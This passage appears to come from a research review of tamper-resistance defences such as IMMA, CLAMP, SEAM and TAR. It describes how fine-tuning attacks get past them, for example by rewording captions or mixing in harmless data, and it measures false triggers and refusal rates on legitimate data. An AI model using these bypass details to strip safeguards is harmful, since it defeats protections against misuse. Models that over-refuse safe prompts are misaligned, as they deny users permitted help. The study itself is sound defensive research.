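Much of IMMA's protection depended on the defender's caption. When the attacker trained on the same 20 pictures and changed only the captions, the average ratio fell by more than half. That change should have mattered little if IMMA had made the style itself hard to learn.

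The artist's name seems to matter most. Li and colleagues measured how strongly the weight changes from immunization amplified different texts in the cross-attention layers. The changes amplified the blocked artist's name by a factor of 58 to 111, but other artists' names in the same sentence by only 11 to 15, and left random directions almost unchanged. This fits IMMA's design, in which every rehearsal uses the same caption and the defender changes only the layers that process it.

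Some of the drop may have a simpler cause, though the result is equally bad for the artist. A model that no longer connects the name "Van Gogh" with his style can still respond to a request for an oil painting with swirling brushstrokes and thick paint. Li and colleagues don't specify which caption they used to generate the final pictures. If they used the description, the immunized model may have come close to the style with little help from fine-tuning. Generating pictures from the description before the attack would show how close the model already was.

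CLAMP depended less on the caption's wording. For Tyler Edlin, it kept about nine tenths of its ratio when the caption changed, so it had apparently blocked something closer to the style. For Van Gogh, it kept less than half, so the method's dependence on the caption can vary widely between artists.

### What the original tests had changed

Zheng and Yeh's own results had looked much better. In one experiment, they erased ten kinds of object, such as parachutes and churches, from image models, then used LoRA to restore them. After three epochs, a classifier recognized the erased object in 45.5% of the undefended models' pictures but only 2.2% of the immunized models'. The attacker had 20 new pictures, but they came from the same generator and the same caption as the defender's. Like SOPHON's split-half test, this experiment tests only whether the defence works on new samples of the same data.

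Two of the other experiments did change the text. In one, the attacker taught the generator to draw a particular object, such as someone's chair, by attaching a made-up word to a few photographs. The defender had used a different made-up word, but IMMA still made the object harder to learn in most cases. The average ratio, measured by DINO, was 36.6 when the attacker trained only the new word and 12.0 when the attacker trained the model's weights. However, each object had only four to six photographs, so the defender and the attacker presumably used the same ones.

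The other experiment concerned nudity. The defender and the attacker each had 50 pictures with their own prompts, and the researchers tested the models on 251 further prompts. After the attack, the undefended model produced 60% less detected nudity than the original Stable Diffusion. The model immunized with IMMA produced 80% less, half as much as the undefended model. All the prompts came from one collection, but the result suggests that protection can carry over to new prompts when the defender's prompts vary.

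Zheng and Yeh also found that a defence prepared for one fine-tuning method worked against another, but their only evidence for this was sample pictures. Sarker and colleagues' main claim about how CLAMP generalizes is that it withstands long fine-tuning of classifiers, image generators and language models. But an attack can last much longer than the rehearsal and still use the same kind of data.

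CLAMP also did well on language models after ordinary fine-tuning, but Li and colleagues took the defence and attack data from a single benchmark, so this test too used new samples of a familiar kind. The attack was also weak. For one of the three models, the immunized version gave harmful answers to 1.2% of requests and the ratio was 79.6, which implies that even the undefended model answered only about 6% of requests harmfully.

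### Five captions instead of one

A defender who expects the attacker to reword the caption could immunize the model with several captions. Li and colleagues tried this with IMMA, dividing the 20 proxy pictures among five captions, such as "A painting by Van Gogh" and "An oil painting by Van Gogh". The table shows the ratios when the attacker used one of these five captions and when they used the description without the name.

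| Artist | One of the five captions | Description without the name |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 20.04 | 6.48 |
| Tyler Edlin | 17.17 | 10.00 |
| Kilian Eng | 19.37 | 12.80 |
| Thomas Kinkade | 15.23 | 4.41 |
| Kelly McKernan | 22.08 | 10.31 |

The average ratio with the description was 8.8, compared with 9.1 when the defender had used a single caption. The additional captions gave no measurable protection against the new wording.

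But all five captions contained the artist's name, the cue on which the protection seems to depend most, and varied only the words around it. A better test would immunize the model with several descriptions that omit the name, then attack it with another such description. The failure shows that a larger proxy does not help if every sample shares a feature that the attacker can leave out, but it does not rule out that varied captions could work.

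*Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (2025) takes a broader approach, in which the defender rehearses fine-tuning with different datasets, methods and settings. This should make the defence less likely to rely on a single cue, but the defender still has to choose the datasets.

### Synthetic pictures as the proxy

In an experiment on classifiers, Li and colleagues gave the defender even less information, only the names of the classes to block. The defender made pictures of these classes with an image generator, FLUX.2, and applied the condition-number method to the pictures, with ImageNet as the permitted data. The attacker trained a new top layer on real photographs for 50 epochs.

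The table compares this defender with one who had the real photographs. The ratio uses accuracy instead of similarity and averages results from five points during the attack. VMMRdb-196 is a collection of vehicle photographs from the internet.

| Blocked dataset | Final accuracy, undefended | Final accuracy, real proxy | Final accuracy, synthetic proxy | Ratio, real proxy | Ratio, synthetic proxy |
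|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 32.95% | 28.08% | 33.04% | 20.99 | 6.71 |
| Flowers-102 | 78.11% | 78.73% | 79.91% | 5.61 | −4.98 |
| VMMRdb-196 | 14.70% | 10.81% | 15.31% | 35.58 | 6.45 |

By the end of the attack, the models immunized on synthetic pictures were slightly more accurate than the undefended ones on all three datasets. The positive ratios for the two vehicle datasets therefore come from slower learning earlier in the attack, and an attacker could overcome that delay by training longer. On flowers, the defence had little effect even with real photographs.

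The 2022 source-only method used synthesized digits to make a classifier fail on real ones, but that result covered only the classifier as released. Here the attacker could train the model on real photographs, which is a harder test.

The comparison may exaggerate the disadvantage of the synthetic FLUX.2 pictures, because the defender with real photographs had the attacker's own training set. FLUX.2 may also have drawn some of the 196 car models in Stanford Cars inaccurately. Testing a third defender with real photographs that the attacker did not have would show how much of the loss comes from the pictures being synthetic.

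## False triggers on permitted data near the boundary

Honest users can trigger a block if they change equipment, work in a field such as virology or computer security that shares material with the blocked domain, or overlook a few harmful samples in a large dataset. Researchers have studied these cases far less than attacks.

### When the permitted data changes

A model that blocks unfamiliar data may also fail on permitted data that has changed. Wang and colleagues trained a digit reader to work only on images like those in MNIST. It scored 98.9% on MNIST but only 13.8% on USPS, compared with 86.4% for an ordinary model. This drop helps a defender who wants to keep customers from using the model elsewhere, but it could also hurt a permitted user. If a post office replaced its scanners, and its images went from resembling MNIST to resembling USPS, the restricted reader could lose 85 points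 of accuracy and become unusable, compared with a loss of 12.5 points for an ordinary model.

A protected model can fail on images that are no harder to read than the ones it was trained on. For example, a customer with a model for MNIST-M, where the digits have varied backgrounds, might remove the backgrounds to improve accuracy. The images would then look like plain MNIST. An ordinary model trained on MNIST-M is more accurate on MNIST (97.0%) than on MNIST-M (91.3%), but the protected model's accuracy drops from 89.1% on MNIST-M to 14.7% on MNIST.

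Source-only training cannot distinguish these customers from misusers, because both submit the same digits in a new style. Some later methods may be sensitive to even smaller changes. Source-only H-NTL trains the model to fail on blurred copies of permitted photographs, so a dirty lens might trigger the block.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that a company could train a recommendation system on adults' data and block its use by teenagers. People aged 17 and 18 probably produce similar data, and the total variation bound limits how differently a released model can perform on similar data. The company would have to either let the system work for older teenagers or make it worse for the youngest adults.

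The post office could try fine-tuning the reader on images from its new scanners. But an attacker would also use fine-tuning to unlock the model, so a defence like SOPHON that blocks the attacker's fine-tuning would probably block the post office's too. The defender could include images from many scanners in the permitted data before release, but would have to predict future equipment as well as future misuse.

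### Fine-tuning on ordinary tasks

For language models, the easiest test is to fine-tune a protected model on tasks unrelated to harm. Wang, Zhu and Wang did this with SEAM on four tasks. The table gives the scores after fine-tuning.

| Task | No defence | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| SST2: judging whether film reviews are positive | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| AGNEWS: sorting news by topic | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| GSM8K: school mathematics | 18.8% | 17.3% |
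| AlpacaEval: following general instructions | 40.4% | 43.7% |

The differences are small and go in both directions. Chen and colleagues got similar results for SDD when they fine-tuned protected models on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The pre-trained model's MMLU score rose from 45.8% to 45.9%, and the chat model's from 47.0% to 49.1%. On OpenBookQA, the pre-trained model's score rose from 31.8% to 32.6%, and the chat model's from 33.0% to 35.0%. Chen and colleagues do not give scores for unprotected models after the same training, so the protected models might still have gained less than unprotected ones would have.

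These results show that the defence doesn't break the model every time someone fine-tunes it. They reveal little about how it would treat a toxicologist's data, because film reviews and news reports have almost nothing in common with the harmful questions in BeaverTails. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* also recommends testing on tasks that a model does badly at without training, to check whether it can still learn. The SEAM scores were measured only after training, so they don't show how much either model learned.

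SEAM can also worsen a model's performance before any fine-tuning. It lowered the zero-shot score only from 51.6% to 50.8% on Llama 2, but from 61.5% to 55.2% on the Llama 3 model with eight billion weights. That drop affects everyone who downloads the Llama 3 model, however far their data is from the boundary.

### Sensitive questions with harmless answers

Wang, Zhu and Wang also tested permitted data closer to the boundary, using OR-Bench, a collection of prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, and that overcautious models often refuse. They randomly sampled 2,000 of the prompts, had GPT-5-mini answer them, and fine-tuned an undefended Llama 2 model and a SEAM model on the pairs for three epochs. They then measured each model's general ability and, with the XSTest benchmark, how often it refused safe and unsafe prompts.

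| Model | Refuses safe prompts | Refuses unsafe prompts | Zero-shot score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, before | 24% | 100% | 51.6% |
| No defence, after | 14% | 90% | 52.6% |
| SEAM, before | 16% | 100% | 50.8% |
| SEAM, after | 8% | 98% | 52.4% |

The SEAM model refused fewer safe prompts than the undefended model both before and after fine-tuning. It also kept refusing nearly all the unsafe prompts and lost no general ability. An honest user with this dataset would have been better off with the SEAM model.

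The test was unlikely to cause a collapse, though, because the researchers used LoRA instead of training all the weights. In their other experiments, even harmful data did limited damage with LoRA. Four LoRA attacks left the SEAM model with zero-shot scores between 43.6% and 48.6%, whereas a strong attack on all the weights reduced the score to 25.8%. The score rose after training on OR-Bench and fell after the harmful LoRA attacks, which is some evidence that the sensitive prompts pushed the weights in a different direction from the harmful data. The test doesn't show what would happen if a user trained all the weights at a high learning rate.

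The prompts are also an easy kind of borderline data. A question about how to kill a computer process shares a word with a question about murder, but the answers have nothing in common. Borderline data is harder when it shares knowledge with the harmful data, as a virology course does with a bioweapons project. If the harmful data taught a model how viruses spread, the course notes might push its weights in much the same direction.

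SDD might be more prone to this kind of false trigger, and Chen and colleagues do not report a test with borderline data. Some of the harmful questions in its training are about drugs, so a pharmacist who asks which medicines are dangerous together may also get an unrelated answer. The pharmacist would then have to train the model to stop giving unrelated answers, as an attacker would. If Chen and colleagues are right that such training damages the model's general ability, the pharmacist's training should damage it too, because their argument does not depend on whether the new answers are harmful.

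Content moderators need a model to read hateful text in order to label it. Whether a defence hurts them depends on whether it blocks a task or a kind of input, a choice that also arose with SOPHON. If RepNoise fully turned harmful representations into noise, it would make moderation impossible. Simple classifiers could still recognize harmful text after RepNoise was applied, which was a bad sign for the defence but helps moderators.

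### Knowledge that two fields share

Studies that fine-tune a protected model on legitimate biology, chemistry or security data are hard to find. Most of the evidence on neighbouring fields comes from models tested before such fine-tuning, and much of it is about defences that are not self-degrading.

The 2024 experiments with TAR give an early indication of how much other knowledge a model loses when one field is blocked. The researchers blocked one field at a time in a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights. They measured the blocked knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, and the remaining knowledge with MMLU, leaving out the subjects related to the blocked field.

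| Blocked field | Unrelated MMLU subjects, before and after the defence | WMDP questions, before and after the defence | WMDP, average after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3% → 54.7% | 70.5% → 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 68.2% → 56.5% | 47.8% → 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% → 60.7% | 46.4% → 23.6% | 28.6% |

The model lost between 7.5 and 12.6 points on subjects not directly related to the blocked field. The losses on related subjects were presumably larger, but the main results don't include them.

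The WMDP scores show a loss for honest experts. As *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* explains, the questions test expert knowledge close to hazardous knowledge, not the hazardous knowledge itself. A biologist working on vaccines would presumably need much of it too. A fall in accuracy from 70.5% to 28.1%, where guessing gives 25%, is a success for the defender, but it also makes the model nearly useless to that biologist. Fine-tuning might not help, since accuracy averaged only 35.2% after the fine-tuning attacks.

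In a more recent study, *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained small language models from scratch with medicine as the blocked field, and separately measured biology, the nearest permitted field. They first removed the most strongly medical documents, a fifth of the training text. Then, once every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took a step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them.

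The table shows results for models with about a billion weights. Task loss is higher when a model gives correct answers a lower probability. The task loss figures are increases over a model trained on all the documents. The last column shows how many million tokens (words or pieces of words) of medical text an attacker needed to bring the model's error on medical text back to the unfiltered model's level.

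| Method | General subjects | Biology | Medicine | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 |
| Removing medical words and phrases | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 |
| Removing documents, then RMU | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 |
| DETER | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 |

DETER damaged biology about a seventh as much as medicine, but nearly four times as much as general subjects. Removing the documents caused most of the damage to biology, raising the loss by 0.44 even without the extra steps. DETER was also more selective than RMU, which did nearly twice as much damage to biology. A defence can therefore protect a field better than an alternative does and damage a neighbouring field less. However, the attacker's 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of the text the model had trained on.

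Another of their experiments shows how a general test can miss damage to a neighbouring field. Optimizers store running averages of past gradients. Glarou and Jaggi normally kept one set for ordinary training and another for the steps that suppress medicine, but they also tried sharing a single set. In a model with 113 million weights, sharing barely changed the error on general text. Compared with the unfiltered model, that error was 0.02 lower with separate averages and 0.01 lower with shared ones. On biology text, the error rose by 0.57 with separate averages and by 25.60 with shared ones.

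The zero-shot score in the SEAM results could also hide the loss of everything a virologist finds useful in a model. MMLU, one of the four benchmarks in that average, covers 57 subjects. If all subjects counted equally, a model that dropped from 45% to chance on three of them would lose about one point on MMLU and about 0.3 points on the zero-shot score.

Narrowing the block helps somewhat but makes it easier to undo. When Glarou and Jaggi suppressed only the medical words in a document, less of the damage spread to biology, but attackers could restore the medical knowledge with less training. The attackers fine-tuned only on medical text, so it is unclear how easily a biologist could repair the damage to biology.

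The boundary can also look clean because of where the researchers drew it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models (2026)* describes models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse on viral proteins but not on others, at sizes from 35 million to three billion weights. This is encouraging for people who study human or plant proteins, but vaccine designers work with viral proteins, so for them all the blocked data is legitimate.

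*Deep Ignorance (2025)* tested harmless fine-tuning of language models trained without texts related to biological threats. Fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles, did not accidentally restore the dangerous knowledge. That is reassuring for the defender, but it does not show whether a biology department could successfully fine-tune such a model on its own papers.

### A few harmful samples in a harmless dataset

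A company that fine-tunes a self-degrading model on customer conversations may include some harmful ones by accident. A short calculation suggests that a small share of harmful conversations should not ruin the fine-tuned model.

Let $p$ be the share of harmful samples, and let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be the gradients on harmful and ordinary data, as in the account of SEAM. Suppose the rest of the company's data has the same gradient as the defender's ordinary data. The average gradient is then $p\,g_a + (1-p)\,g_b$, and a small step of size $\eta$ changes the error on ordinary data by about

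$$-\eta\,\lVert g_b\rVert^2\,\big[(1-p) - p\,r\,c\big],$$

where $r$ is the length of $g_a$ divided by the length of $g_b$, and $-c$ is the cosine between them. The step does harm only if the bracket is negative, which requires

$$p > \frac{1}{1+rc}.$$

The ordinary samples repair more than the harmful ones damage as long as the share of harmful samples is below a threshold. If the cosine between the two gradients is −0.6, the threshold is 62.5% when the gradients are equally long and 25% when the harmful gradient is five times as long.

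Wang, Zhu and Wang tested mixtures of BeaverTails and Alpaca in which up to a fifth of the samples were harmful.

| Share of harmful samples | No defence: harmfulness / zero-shot score | SEAM: harmfulness / zero-shot score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% / 51.2% | 4.0% / 51.5% |
| 5% | 27.5% / 53.2% | 5.5% / 52.6% |
| 20% | 76.6% / 51.5% | 9.5% / 50.8% |

The researchers describe a gradual loss of general ability as the share of harmful data grows, but their figures hardly show one. The SEAM model's zero-shot score stayed between 50.7% and 52.6% across all five mixtures they tried. The company would keep a working model that is much less harmful than the one it would get without the defence.

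This test could not have produced a full collapse either. The researchers used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, at which even purely harmful data lowers the zero-shot score only to 42.7%. They do not report results for mixtures at the higher rates that reduce the model to guessing, so a company using such a rate might see different results.

A related experiment at the same learning rate combined training on harmful data with a term for ordinary instructions, weighted at a fifth of the harmful term. The zero-shot score was 44.6%. General ability therefore begins to suffer at a harmful share somewhere between one fifth and five sixths. The calculated threshold of 62.5% lies in that range, but the range is too wide to confirm it.

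A high threshold protects careless users, but it also helps attackers who add harmless data, as Kuo, Smith and Yadav did when they attacked SEAM. Lowering the threshold would make such attacks damage the model more, but it would also expose more honest users to a collapse.

### What a fair test would contain

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* defines trainability using an arbitrarily chosen harmless dataset. Most harmless datasets are far from the boundary, so a defence can easily pass a test that uses one. A fair test would deliberately use the hardest legitimate data, such as virology coursework, reports on security flaws that developers have already fixed, or posts that moderators have labelled. People who work in those fields should select the data, and the model should do poorly on the tasks being tested before it is trained.

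The tester would then fine-tune a protected and an unprotected model in the same way and compare the changes. If $A$ is a model's score before training and $A'$ its score afterwards, a simple measure of the false trigger is

$$(A'_{\text{protected}} - A_{\text{protected}}) - (A'_{\text{unprotected}} - A_{\text{unprotected}}).$$

A clearly negative value means that training did more damage, or less good, than it would have without the defence. For SEAM's zero-shot scores, the value is +0.6 points after training on OR-Bench and zero when 20% of the training data is harmful. It is about −23 after an attack that trains all the weights on purely harmful data at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$.

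That last figure matters because a test for false triggers means little unless harmful data would cause a real trigger under the same settings. The tester should train all the weights, use learning rates at which harmful data causes a collapse, and vary the harmful share of the data from zero to 100%. The tester should score the user's own task and the neighbouring subjects separately, and also measure general ability and harmfulness.

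For image models, the equivalent is to change the permitted test images gradually, for example by blurring or darkening them, and compare the protected model with an ordinary one at each step. Hong and colleagues came close to this when they turned coloured digits white, but they tested only one abrupt change and did not include an ordinary model.

Even a good test might leave some legitimate users blocked. If a security team and a criminal fine-tune on the same collection of attack code with the same settings, they will get the same model. A defence in the weights can't stop the criminal without also stopping the security team, so the designers have to decide whether blocking the criminal is worth the loss to the security team.
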